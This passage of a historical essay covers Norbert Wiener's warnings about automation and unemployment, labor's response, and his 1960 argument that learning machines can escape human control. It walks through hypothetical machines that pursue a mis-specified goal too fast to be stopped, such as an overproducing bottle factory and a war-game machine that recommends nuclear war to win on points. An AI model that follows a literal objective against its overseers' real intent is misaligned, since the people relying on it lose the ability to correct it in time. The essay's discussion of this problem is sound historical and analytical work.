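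The example also shows why Wiener wanted the union to own part of the business. The ceiling is the same whoever owns the machine, but the $3,000 saving would normally go to the factory owner, or to the customers if competition forced prices down. Wiener was looking for a way to get some of it to labor.

This argument seems right for both mechanical trades and office work, and Wiener thought the machine "plays no favorites" between manual and white-collar labor. He made exceptions for small businesses, which could not afford the equipment, and for work so varied that almost every job would need a new program. He therefore expected the wholesale grocer and the automobile manufacturer to use automatic machinery, but not the corner grocery or the corner garage. Farm laborers also had some protection, because of the ground they cover and the changing crops and weather.

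Extending the argument from particular jobs to the whole economy is much harder. Wiener said the key word was "competition", and many workers don't compete with the machine. The mechanic who keeps it running may become more valuable as the factory comes to depend on it. Cheaper goods may also sell in larger numbers, or leave customers with money to spend on other things, which somebody has to be hired to make.

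Wiener had two answers. The first was that once machines could handle routine judgment, a person of average ability or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". This assumes that nearly everything such a person could do is routine, which is hard to reconcile with his own example of the corner garage. The second was that the change would come fast and employers would handle it badly. He expected industrialists to install whatever brought a quick profit, as they had in lumber and mining, and leave the public to "pick up the pieces". The unemployment that followed would make the depression of the thirties look like "a pleasant joke". It might ruin even the industries that had bought the machines, but an individual owner could take his profit and get out before the crash.

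That second answer is better economics, because each employer can gain by cutting his wage bill, but when they all do it, they lose customers. The argument holds only if the change comes quickly and governments and unions do very little about it.

### "The Machine Age"

In 1949 The New York Times invited Wiener to say what the ultimate machine age was likely to be. Lester Markel, the Sunday editor, was dissatisfied with Wiener's draft, so Wiener rewrote it at his request. In August the paper asked for the first draft back to combine it with the second. By then Wiener was in Mexico and his copy was in his office at MIT. He replied that retrieving it would annoy several people, and he gave up on the article. It sat in the MIT archives until Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, came across it in December 2012. Markoff, a reporter for the paper, told the story more than sixty years after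 the invitation.

In the essay, "The Machine Age", Wiener tried to explain to newspaper readers why the new machines could do so much. Somebody who multiplies on paper follows rigid, memorized rules. An abacus applies the same rules with balls on a wire, a desk calculator applies them with gears, and an electronic computer applies them far faster. None of these devices replaces real thought, because the work was already routine when people did it on paper. Wiener concluded that, roughly, a machine could take over any task that people know how to do "in a clear and intelligible way".

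He was more careful about economics here than in the letter to Reuther. He said nobody could yet state when it would pay to use a machine instead of a person. Still, he expected routine factory employees to lose value until they were "not worth hiring at any price".

Wiener warned that if we combined these machines with the way the present factory system values human beings, we would be in for "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". The factory system values workers at the price of their labor. This may be unfair, but workers can survive under it as long as that price is high enough to live on. Once machines push the price toward zero, a society that values people only by that price has no reason to keep them fed.

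So Wiener blamed the valuation at least as much as the machine. But he wrote that even the brightest future of mechanical abundance would not make up for the pains of transition unless people were both humane and intelligent about it.

### Reuther's answer

Reuther did take him seriously. The Reuther Library in Detroit holds copies of their correspondence from 1949 to 1952. Wiener wrote in his memoir that Reuther understood his problems and was willing to publicize his ideas in the union's journals. He found in Reuther and the men around him the broader "union statesmanship" he had failed to find on his first attempts.

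In July 1950, a month after the Korean War began, Wiener also wrote to Reuther that preparing for war would slow social progress and perhaps reverse it. Noble quotes Wiener's fear that certain types of businessmen and military men would welcome the chance to get rid of the unions "once and for all", and that this could turn into fascism. Wiener saw his quarrel with the military and his support for labor as connected.

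For a while Wiener and Reuther considered setting up a permanent joint council of scientists and trade unionists to deal with technological change. Triclot says only that it failed "for different reasons". Reuther's losing interest probably wasn't the main one, since in a speech some years later, after the CIO and AFL had merged, he still hoped for "some formal mechanism" to bring labor and science closer together. Perhaps neither man had much time to run a council. Reuther had contracts to negotiate, and Wiener disliked administration. It is also unclear what the council would have done, since it could only have advised on machines that others owned.

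By then Reuther had another way of dealing with the problem. In the spring of 1950, less than a year after Wiener's letter, the UAW signed a contract with General Motors that promised workers a rise in real wages every year. Coben (1950), who was suspicious of the deal, reports that the company's president said he would not have had the courage to promise this without a clear understanding about technological progress. In other words, the union would accept new machines, and its members would get part of the gain.

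This differs from both courses Wiener had proposed. In the example above, the workers who keep their jobs get a share of the $3,000 saving without having to own the machine, but those who lose their jobs get none of it.

### The unions and automation in the 1950s

The UAW held to this policy. Irving Bluestone, later one of its vice presidents, told Noble's readers, in effect, that suppression was not an option. The union believed that resistance had historically proved futile and that higher productivity gave it something to bargain over.

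In a resolution passed at its 1955 convention, the UAW welcomed automation but refused to trust "in luck or in blind economic forces". Noble thinks Wiener's approaches to Reuther partly prompted the resolution. That is plausible, and the text refers to a "Second Industrial Revolution", as Wiener did. But the car companies were installing automatic equipment at the time, so the union would have needed a policy anyway.

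Reuther gave Congress some numbers the same year. According to Time's *Automation*, he cited a case in which 41 workers did what had taken 117. He wanted the following protections:

- guaranteed wages and extra unemployment benefits
- advance notice of new machinery
- retraining at the company's expense

These measures partly address Wiener's worry about a collapse in spending. *The CIO Faces Automation*, an article in the magazine Dissent, quotes Reuther's argument that labor's program would help stabilize purchasing power during "the transition years". But Noble judged that the unions concentrated almost entirely on protecting existing jobs and did little for people already unemployed.

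The UAW came closest to contesting who controls the machines in a dispute over a single drill. In 1960 General Motors installed a tape-controlled drill at a Detroit plant and gave the programming to an engineer outside the union. The union argued that programming was just a new form of the planning that toolmakers had always done. In 1961 the arbitrator agreed, and considerable work went back to union members. Wiener had told Reuther that taping the machine would be the skilled part of the job, so the union was right to fight for the programming.

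The union passed up a larger opportunity. In 1960 the designer F. P. Caruthers urged the UAW to demand a control system he had built so that operators could program it themselves on the shop floor. Noble found no sign that the union ever raised it in negotiations. Demanding the system would have been a much cheaper way to shape the technology than going into manufacturing.

Not every union was as accommodating. In *Adapt or Resist?*, Parker (2022) compared two American cases between 1950 and 1975. Industrial unions cautiously embraced automation, while the New York typographers fought it, and Parker argued that they differed because of how many occupations each union represented. This makes sense because a union of many trades can survive losing one, while a typographers' union depends entirely on typesetting. The typographers therefore had the most reason to heed Wiener's warning in the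 forties, but they were among the unions that failed to act on it.

### How good was the forecast?

Wiener expected a crisis between 1959 and 1969, but his dates were wrong. He was even gloomier in August 1950, when he said that Russia and the new machines together might drive the country into a "decade or more of ruin and despair", according to a Brooklyn Daily Eagle story reprinted on the website Afflictor. An AI safety researcher later criticized him for these predictions, and the criticism was partly fair.

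Official figures show that his prediction was far off. American unemployment was about 25 percent at the bottom of the Depression. In the twenty years after his letter, the yearly average never reached 7 percent. Payroll jobs outside farming rose from about 45 million in 1950 to about 70 million in 1969. Even factory jobs, which he expected to vanish, rose from about 14 million to more than 18 million.

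The two-year forecast is harder to judge. The Korean War began ten months after the letter, and unemployment fell to about 3 percent. But the forecast depended on a war that forced industry to replace its workers at once, and the United States didn't call up nearly enough people for Korea to do that.

In some places, the machine arrived when Wiener had predicted. In 1959, ten years after the letter, Texaco put a refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, under full digital computer control, according to Noble. During the 1960s, refineries linked computers to both the measuring instruments and the valves, the design Wiener had described to Reuther. Refineries were easier to automate than car plants because liquids flow through pipes, while a person or machine has to lift and move car parts. The refining industry employed 113,800 production workers in 1947 and 112,500 in 1957, but only 81,900 by 1964.

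Other industries were losing jobs too. In 1961 the UAW told a House subcommittee that production in its industries had risen 50 percent since 1947 while employment had fallen 3 percent. Noble cites an estimate that industry nationwide lost 1.1 million production jobs between 1957 and 1961 while output grew. President Kennedy called unemployment from automation the major domestic challenge of the decade. AFL-CIO president George Meany said automation was becoming "a curse to our society", although Time's *Smash the Machines* called this strange to hear when 70 million people were at work.

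Then the economy grew quickly and the alarm faded. Noble attributes much of the growth to spending on the Vietnam War and thinks it hid the damage. That may explain some of the timing in the late sixties, but not why the number of jobs kept growing for decades after the war ended.

A more flattering explanation is that people listened to the warning and avoided the disaster. Wiener was inclined to believe something like this. Time's *Come the Revolution* describes him as guest of honor at a dinner of managers, warning them that automatic factories might come too quickly. By 1956 he thought managers had become much more aware of the social dangers, and he was proud that he might be partly responsible. He had also become more hopeful because fewer immigrants were arriving to take unskilled jobs, immigrants' grandchildren didn't want that kind of work, and the Air Force was training thousands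 of young men to look after complicated equipment. He now thought it "quite possible, although it is not certain" that the automatic factory was coming at just the right time.

So Wiener had largely withdrawn his forecast before enough time had passed to prove it wrong. The union agreements helped some workers with better severance pay and retraining, but those measures don't create 25 million jobs. Most of the explanation must be that other kinds of work became available.

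Wiener was right that machines would take over routine judgment and that people who competed with them would lose. But his prediction of mass unemployment was wrong about the mechanism as well as the date, because he reasoned as though displaced workers would have nowhere to go.

Telephone operator jobs have nearly disappeared, but without the consequences for the country that Wiener predicted. In 1955 Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, called fears about automation "just plain silly" and pointed out that the number of operators had grown by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950, despite dial telephones. His figures were correct, but today the United States has only a few thousand operators.

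Factory work has followed a similar path more slowly. It peaked at about 19.5 million jobs in 1979 and had fallen below 13 million by 2025. Its share of payroll jobs fell from about 31 percent in 1950 to about 8 percent in 2025. Imports and the growth of services account for much of the decline, so we can't attribute all of it to the automation Wiener predicted. Total payroll employment still grew, reaching nearly 160 million by 2025.

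This doesn't prove that displaced workers will always find other work. They found it in the sixties because the machines of the time could handle only a narrow range of judgment, which left the corner garage and most of the rest of the economy to people. If a machine could also do nearly all of that work, displaced workers could no longer rely on finding other jobs, and Wiener's reasoning would be much more likely to be right.

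The early evidence on AI is mixed. In 2025 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 percent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces tasks instead of assisting with them, the distinction Wiener was making when he stressed competition. But they showed up mostly in hiring and hardly at all in pay, while a simple wage ceiling should affect both. In the same year Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Danish records. Both studies are too early to show much about the AI systems of 2026, and neither found anything close to the general unemployment that Wiener predicted for the sixties.

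## How did Wiener think machines could escape human control?

In his letter to Reuther, Wiener worried about machines that would do exactly what their owners wanted. Ten years later, in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on December 27, 1959, he also warned that machines might do something nobody wanted, including their owners. *Science* published the lecture the following May.

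Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with something people often said about computers, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. They took this to mean that a machine must always stay under its maker's control, and that a person could step in at any time and change what it was doing. Wiener thought they were wrong. His argument has four steps:

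1. Machines that learn can do things their designers did not foresee.
2. They work so fast that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished.
3. To stop a machine in time, people need to know that it is going wrong, so a switch is not enough.
4. Therefore, when people can't step in quickly enough, they had better be sure beforehand that the machine has the purpose they really want.

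### The program that beat its programmer

Wiener's main evidence for the first step was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM. Burck (1964), in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, put the number of choices in a game of checkers at 10⁴⁰, far too many for even the fastest computer to work through. So the program had to judge positions by a rough score.

Wiener (1964), in *God & Golem, Inc.*, explained how such a score works. Let *C* stand for how much of the board a player commands, *M* for how freely the pieces can move, and *N* for the number of pieces. The program gives each of these a weight and adds them up:

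score = *aC* + *bM* + *cN*

It then makes the legal move with the highest score. If the weights *a*, *b* and *c* never change, an opponent who finds one good trick can keep using it. A learning program reviews its past games, calculates which weights would have favored the positions that led to wins, and uses those weights from then on.

As sample weights, Wiener gave 9, 4, 4 and 10, 3, 2. Here is what the change does to a choice between two moves, with made-up numbers for the positions:

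| | *C* | *M* | *N* | Score with 9, 4, 4 | Score with 10, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 65 | 62 |
| Move B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 68 | 61 |

The program now selects A instead of B. The programmer chose the rule for adjusting the weights, but not the new weights or the new move.

In the lecture, Wiener said that a program of this kind could clearly outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours. Samuel's 1959 paper gave a figure of 8 or 10 hours, so Wiener was not exaggerating. Samuel had given the program the rules of the game, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features whose correct weights he didn't know.

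Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. His best argument, in the 1964 book, is that Samuel should have had no trouble beating the program if he had foreseen everything it would do, yet for a considerable period he lost to it rather consistently. Wiener admitted that Samuel was no checkers expert and could win again after a little instruction. Later in 1964 Burck reported that the program was consistently beating Samuel, perhaps because it had improved in the meantime.

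This is good evidence that a programmer can fail to foresee what his program will do. It is much weaker evidence that he can lose control of it, because the program only played checkers and Samuel could switch it off at any time. Wiener had explained part of the reason in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he distinguished a machine's fixed constraints from the preferences it can change. Samuel's program could change its strategy but not the rules of checkers. Wiener thought that if the designer of a learning machine forgot to build in the rules as constraints, it might turn "without notice" into a machine that does something else.

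He was also more careful about predicting dates than he had been with Reuther. Friends who worked on chess programs expected one to play at master level within 10 to 25 years, and Wiener reported this without endorsing it, since he was not a chess expert. A computer first earned an American master's rating in 1983, within the range his friends had predicted.

### Why a switch is not enough

The second step doesn't require a clever machine. Wiener granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but he saw no reason to think they would do so in time. Just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react to seeing it, people may not work out what an automatic system is doing until long after it has done it. He concluded that our understanding of machines has to speed up as the machines do.

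For the third step, Wiener returned to physiology. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he can't sense his body's position. Wiener thought this could disable a person as badly as paralysis. Someone who can press an off switch but doesn't know when to press it has a similar problem, because feedback requires both information and the power to act on it.

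Wiener thought that when a learning machine works out its own strategy, its designer and operator can no longer follow many of the steps by which it reaches a conclusion. As a result, they might not notice a bad side effect until it was too late to prevent it.

By 1964, automatic safeguards called "failsafe" devices were in fashion, especially for nuclear weapons. They are meant to ensure that a machine breaks down harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. Wiener considered them useful against a danger that somebody already understood, but nearly useless against one that nobody had recognized. He also wanted people to be able to take over. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could grab when he saw a tree coming. Taking over also depends on recognizing the danger, which is easy when the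 danger is a tree.

### The bottle factory

In the lecture Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt because, by the time he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier, he has an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell.

Wiener gave no figures, so suppose that the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day, and that customers stop buying 180 days before the owner finds out. The number of unsold bottles is the daily output multiplied by the delay:

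10,000 × 180 = 1,800,000

If the factory is ten times as fast, the same delay leaves 18 million bottles. To keep the pile down to 1.8 million, the owner would have to notice within 18 days. This is what Wiener meant when he said that understanding must keep up with the machine's performance. If the owner speeds up the factory but not his checks, his possible loss grows in the same proportion.

The owner wanted to make money, but he told the machine to make bottles. As long as the bottles sold, he could have run the factory for years without noticing that these were two different goals. When the market changed, the factory still worked, but making bottles no longer made money.

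He would have saved most of his money by counting his stock every week, because he would have stopped at about 70,000 unsold bottles even with the same bad goal. Programming the factory to follow customers' orders would also have saved most of it, since the factory would then have stopped by itself, however rarely he checked. This disaster needed both a badly chosen goal and a long delay, which is why the last step of Wiener's argument applies only where people can't step in.

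### Getting what you ask for

Choosing a better goal is harder than the bottle factory example suggests, because people who state a goal leave out whatever they take for granted. Wiener used old stories about magic to explain this. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a lazy boy uses a spell to make a broom fetch water. The broom does it promptly and efficiently, but the boy doesn't know the words that stop it, and he is about to drown when the sorcerer comes home. Wiener pointed out that even if the right spell had been in his master's library, the boy might have drowned while looking it up.

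The grimmest of the stories is W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". A retired soldier brings a charm back from India that grants three wishes, and a father uses it to wish for £200. Soon a man from the son's factory tells the family that the machinery has killed him and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is sending them £200. The parents wish their son back, but when something knocks at the door in the dark, they use the last wish to make it go away.

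The father never said that he didn't want the money if his son had to die for it, because any human listener would have understood that. In *God & Golem*, Wiener wrote that magic grants exactly what you ask for, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend", and he expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally.

Wiener stated the problem most generally in the lecture, where he argued that we should expect bad results whenever two very different agencies work together without fully communicating what they are trying to do. If one of them is a machine too fast for us to interrupt, he said, we need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what we actually want and not just "a colorful imitation" of it. AI researchers now usually call this wrong-purpose problem the alignment problem, and they still quote his sentence.

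Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it likely that somebody would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A checkers program learns from thousands of games, but no machine could learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. So the programmers would have to train the machine on war games, and somebody would have to make up the rules for winning.

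Suppose the rules of a war game give one point for every enemy base destroyed and deduct nothing for civilians killed at home. A plan that destroys 90 bases and loses every American city scores 90, while keeping the peace scores zero. A machine trained on this game would recommend war. Wiener called such a result "a nominal victory on points" in which the country could lose everything it cares about, including its survival.

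He gave little evidence that either government was planning this. In *God & Golem* he wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict it. He went further in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published in February 1964, a few weeks before his death. He said he had no doubt that people were considering learning machines for this decision, but the only reason he gave was that such ideas were current. He also expected many people to leave survival out of the scoring, and he suggested why. If a nuclear war can only be suicidal, then generals and admirals have lost much of their purpose, and missile companies have lost an ideal market, one in which the customer can use each product only once.

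He also told U.S. News & World Report that he would instead build machines that could show us what would happen if we pushed the button in many different circumstances, and when not to push it.

### The intelligent slave

Wiener had earlier compared machines to slaves to explain what they would do to wages. In the lecture, he used the comparison to show a conflict between two things people want from a slave, intelligence, so that he can help them, and subservience. Wiener thought nobody could have both completely. He supposed that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have dominated their less intelligent masters. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes the same idea from another text of his from 1960, in which he also wrote that complex programming raises "quasi-moral" questions.

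Wiener's comparison of machines to enslaved Greek philosophers is one of his weaker arguments. The philosophers had their own plans before they were enslaved, but a machine may have none, however well it solves problems.

A more limited version of the argument is more convincing. A slave who understands a job much better than his master has to decide what the master's vague orders mean, and the master can't check most of those decisions. The master then depends on the slave's judgment, even if the slave is perfectly loyal. The same would be true of a machine, and the story of the monkey's paw illustrates how badly an obedient servant can interpret an order.

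### People who rule through machines

Wiener worried about who would control machines before he worried much about machines escaping control. In December 1948, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in the French newspaper Le Monde. Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, that would collect information about production, markets and the average person's psychology, work out what was most likely to happen, and find the best decision for the state. He compared it to Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor, which also used probabilities.

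Dubarle treated politics as a game in the mathematical sense, with many players each trying to do as well as they can. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game. It could beat anybody without violence, by offering the choice of "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation".

Dubarle also saw that the machine might fail because people change their behavior in response to events, which keeps changing the rules of the game. His example was the American election of 1948, when the Gallup Poll picked the wrong winner. He thought the game could be stable enough to predict only if the mass of people were ignorant and a skilled player exploited them, or if they were willing to leave their decisions to a few players with special privileges. He feared a world state that used deliberate injustice to keep the masses statistically happy.

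At least in the 1954 edition, Wiener thought the real danger of such a machine was that one person or group would use it to increase their control over everybody else. He dismissed "any danger that it may achieve autonomous control over humanity" because the machine was much too crude. Political leaders might even increase their control without a machine, he thought, by using methods as narrow and indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had invented them.

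He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War. Groups of officials were using game theory to plan military strategy and propaganda, and he described these groups as machine-like.

Wiener then extended the idea to organizations. When an organization uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" rather than as responsible human beings, he argued, it hardly matters that they are flesh and blood. His examples were government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations, and he warned that they could be as deadly as machines of steel. He thought people who left their decisions to such an organization would get the right answers only if they asked the right questions.

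The comparison works well for the wrong-purpose problem. A company that rewards every manager for output could overproduce bottles without a computer, because each person would be doing his job and nobody would be responsible for the total. The comparison fails on speed, since an organization made of people usually can't move much faster than the people outside it. Such an organization also has members who can object, resign or leak information, as long as they haven't completely turned into cogs.

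Wiener wrote in the same chapter that he feared both AI and corporations. Some present-day critics, by contrast, say fears of AI are really displaced fears of corporations.

Between 1954 and 1960, Wiener became more worried about the machines themselves. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had imagined machines conquering mankind. In 1954 Wiener wrote that we shouldn't take Butler too seriously, but in the lecture he said that Butler's catastrophe "comes nearer and nearer" as machines become more efficient. The checkers program was probably a large part of the reason. In 1954 he had thought the techniques for building learning machines were still very imperfect, and five years later one of these machines was beating its programmer.

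### Gadget worshipers

The two dangers, that somebody has too much control and that nobody has enough, can occur together when a person rules over others by means of a machine he doesn't understand. In *God & Golem*, Wiener tried to explain why anyone would want to rule this way.

His explanation was the gadget worshiper, a type of engineer or organizer who is impatient with people because they are undependable and unpredictable. Wiener wrote that you can recognize him by his meek subordinates, who work hard but show little initiative. He is delighted to find that machines can take over some of their work, because a machine never talks back or asks for a day off. Wiener knew the type best from American business, but he thought it existed under communism too.

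Wiener suspected a second motive, which he admitted was hard to prove in any particular case. People want to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision, so they leave it to chance, to their superiors, or to a seemingly objective device they don't fully understand. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. A firing squad gets a few blank cartridges, so each man can think he didn't kill anybody. Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, defended himself by saying he had followed orders. Wiener expected the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

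The two dangers are connected. The gadget worshiper replaces people with machines because people object, but their objections are often one of his best chances of discovering that he has given a bad order or chosen the wrong purpose. A foreman in the bottle factory, for example, would probably have mentioned that the warehouse was full.

The argument doesn't apply to everybody who buys a machine. Most factory owners want lower costs, and many of them would want to be told if a warehouse was full. Wiener also had no figures on how common gadget worship was. When U.S. News & World Report asked him whether people were using computers intelligently, he answered, "In 10 per cent of the cases, yes," but didn't explain where he got the number.

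In the book, Wiener also rejected the hope that robots would let people stop working and thinking. He argued that giving a whole job to a machine takes more thought than doing it oneself, because one has to foresee every stage instead of planning a little way ahead, seeing what happens, and adjusting. He therefore wrote that the future would be a struggle against the limits of our intelligence, not "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on us. He added that people in the past could get away with a poor idea of what they wanted because they weren't powerful enough to do much damage.

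He recommended combining people and machines instead. He thought the brain was much better than a computer at handling vague ideas, and many goals are vague. Nobody could write down complete rules for a good translation, for example. One machine could translate an English text into Danish and another could translate it back for comparison with the original, but a bad translation could still pass this test. Wiener suggested that the machine should offer several versions of each sentence and let an expert choose. The machine could learn from the expert's choices, and might eventually need only an occasional refresher course. Similarly, he wanted medical machines to help the doctor with a diagnosis without finishing it.

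This advice is sensible for translation, where correcting a mistake can usually wait. It doesn't help much in the cases that worried Wiener most, where the machine is too fast for any human critic to follow.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel disagreed with nearly all of this, and *Science* published his reply, which he called a refutation, on September 16, 1960. In the central passage, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He held that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", the belief Wiener had set out to attack. Any intentions the machine seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

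Samuel was right that his program had no will. Wiener had also partly invited the objection, because the genie in one of his stories does have a will and has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him.

But Wiener's argument doesn't need a machine with a will. Samuel treated what the programmer intends and what the programmer specifies as the same thing, and the problem Wiener described arises when they differ. The factory owner intended to make a profit but specified maximum output, so the factory buried the owner in bottles by following its instructions exactly.

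Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is true in one sense. He had put in a procedure for finding good weights, and the procedure produced them. But he had not put in the weights themselves, since by his own account he didn't know them. Samuel and Wiener could both accept this description of the program, but they disagreed about its implications. Wiener seems right about those, because a programmer can't count on having foreseen everything that follows from his instructions.

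Samuel had a better argument, which Burck reported in 1964. He expected computers to change their own rules, program other computers, and even design more powerful ones. But he insisted that they could do none of this until a person had shown them how, and that the person would need a still greater understanding to do that. If that were true, people would always understand an ability before a machine had it, and Wiener's second step would fail.

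His own program is a small counterexample, since he taught it to play checkers better than he could. Today's large AI systems are stronger counterexamples. Companies train them by automatically adjusting enormous numbers of weights, and the engineers can't explain what most of those weights do. They needed to understand the training method but not the skills it produced.

Samuel admitted one apparent exception. Someone might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and such a machine could act independently of people. He guessed that this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

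Samuel never changed his mind about the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He later commented on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952. In that comment, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) said that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified.

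Samuel had a point, since by 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and had not caused a catastrophe. But Wiener's warning was about machines that people can't correct in time, and few computers in 1981 controlled anything where that was a risk. Samuel also noted that computers had become far more capable than Wiener expected in 1952, which was a reason for Samuel to take the warning more seriously.

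Samuel quoted a line from the 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that the machine's dangers were not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel took this as a sign of how level-headed Wiener had once been. The line also describes the bottle factory fairly well. Wiener had become more alarmed by 1960, but human stupidity was still his main worry.

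### What Wiener did not argue

Readers who know today's debates about AI may expect to find several ideas in Wiener that he didn't hold.

Wiener did not predict an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a smarter one. The closest he came was a proof in *God & Golem* that machines could copy themselves. One can feed random electrical noise into a machine, record how it responds, and set up a second machine to respond the same way. Later copies would inherit small errors from earlier ones, so machines could in principle evolve. But Wiener didn't claim that they would become more intelligent this way. Samuel, who thought there was nothing to fear, came closer to predicting an intelligence explosion when he said that computers would design more powerful computers.

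Wiener also did not say that machines would soon be smarter than people. In the lecture, he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising. When U.S. News & World Report asked whether machines might learn more than man, he said certainly not for a long time, "if ever". If it did happen, he thought it would be because people had stopped learning, which he called suicide.

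Wiener didn't believe in a duty to fill the future with as many people as possible. In 1964 he called overpopulation "by far the most serious danger confronting mankind at the moment". When a group of doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, talked about curing old age over dinner, he found the idea "very terrifying". He argued that if nobody died of old age, people who couldn't support themselves would come to outnumber those who could, and doctors would have to decide who should stop living. His forecast about population, like his forecast about jobs, has not held up well.

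Wiener also didn't want to stop research on learning machines. He thought that setting fixed limits to curiosity stunts human intelligence, and that nobody could destroy the knowledge of how to build computers. He compared the situation to that of Adam and Eve after they had eaten the fruit. But he told the interviewer that people could still decide not to use a machine, just as they don't have to use a new weapon as soon as they have made it.

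Wiener made several remarks about human extermination. His line about humanity being wiped out, in the lecture, concerns the lack of data on nuclear war and doesn't predict what a machine will do. In *God & Golem*, he warned that a machine playing a war game would play for victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory ruled that out. A few pages later he gave a remote danger "involving extermination" as an example of what failsafe devices could miss, but he didn't say what the danger would be.

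Wiener believed that machines could help bring about the end of the human race. When the interviewer asked whether machines could declare war and doom all mankind, he answered, "If we let them." The only route he described in any detail was a nuclear war that people had allowed a machine to start. He never described a machine that gets rid of people to pursue its own plans.

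## How left-wing was Wiener?

None of Wiener's warnings about machines depended on left-wing politics, since a bottle factory can bankrupt its owner under any government. But he also had strong opinions about markets, patents and who should pay for science, and his admirers often call him left-leaning and anti-corporate. That label is mostly right, but he also distrusted the Communist Party and said very little about who ought to own the factories.

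### Does competition regulate itself?

Wiener made his most direct attack on free-market economics in the chapter of *Cybernetics* about society. He called the idea that free competition regulates itself a "simple-minded theory" and wrote that Americans had made it an official article of faith. According to the theory, everybody tries to buy low and sell high, prices settle down, and everyone benefits. The market would then be a feedback system, like a thermostat.

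Wiener took his argument from game theory, the mathematics of strategy, which John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had applied to economics in 1944. He argued that when a game has many players, they form coalitions, betray them and form new ones, usually without reaching a stable outcome.

Here is a small game of this kind. Three merchants have $300 to divide, and any two can outvote the third. A and B agree to take $150 each. C then offers B $200 and keeps $100, so B deserts A. A now offers C an even split, and C deserts B. This can go on forever. For a division *a*, *b*, *c* to last, every pair must already be getting the whole $300, or that pair would do better by leaving:

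*a* + *b* ≥ 300, *b* + *c* ≥ 300, *a* + *c* ≥ 300

Adding these up gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 900. The merchants would need $450 between them, and they have only $300.

The mathematics is right, but it shows less about markets than Wiener thought. The merchants are fighting over a fixed sum, while people who trade usually both gain. In 1963 the economists Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that, under standard assumptions and with very many small traders, the only outcomes that no coalition can improve on are those that competitive prices produce. So Wiener described fairly well how a few big companies divide up an industry, but not how the wheat market works. His point about booms and crashes was stronger, since a feedback system that responds late can overshoot, as his gun barrel did.

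His use of game theory here is also odd. As Triclot notes, Wiener ended the same chapter by rejecting mathematics as a guide to politics, with von Neumann's games in mind. This isn't quite a contradiction, because he could show that game theory fails to support the free market without believing in game theory himself. But he also thought that social statistics always cover too short a period to be reliable, which is awkward for someone who wanted more planning.

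The passage on automation in *Cybernetics* is about as radical as Wiener got. He wrote that it could not be good to judge automation by the money it saves. He complained that the open market, which its supporters called the "fifth freedom", had become a slogan of the National Association of Manufacturers and the Saturday Evening Post. He wanted a society based on "human values other than buying or selling", and thought getting there would take "a good deal of planning and a good deal of struggle". He hoped the struggle would be one of ideas, and if it wasn't, "who knows?" He didn't say who would do the planning.

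### Can anybody own information?

Wiener also objected to treating information as a commodity. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he described American orthodoxy as holding that a thing is worth whatever it will bring in the open market. He wanted to show that this belief made people misunderstand information, and declined to argue about whether it was moral.

Information is a worse commodity than gold. Gold keeps its value as it passes from hand to hand, and two bars are worth twice as much as one. In the theory that Wiener and Claude Shannon developed, a message carries more information the less likely it was. Learning which of eight horses with equal chances of winning won a race gives you log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but hearing it again gives you nothing, because you already know. Information also goes out of date, so Wiener thought a country could not stockpile scientific secrets like gold and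 had to keep learning.

Triclot counts this among the arguments in which Wiener drew a political conclusion directly from his science, here that intellectual property law should change. The conclusion doesn't follow from the science alone, because people will pay for information they don't have, and patents exist partly to make that possible. The argument isn't especially left-wing either. Kenneth Arrow, a mainstream economist, described a related problem in 1962. A buyer can't tell what information is worth until he has it, and then he has no reason to pay.

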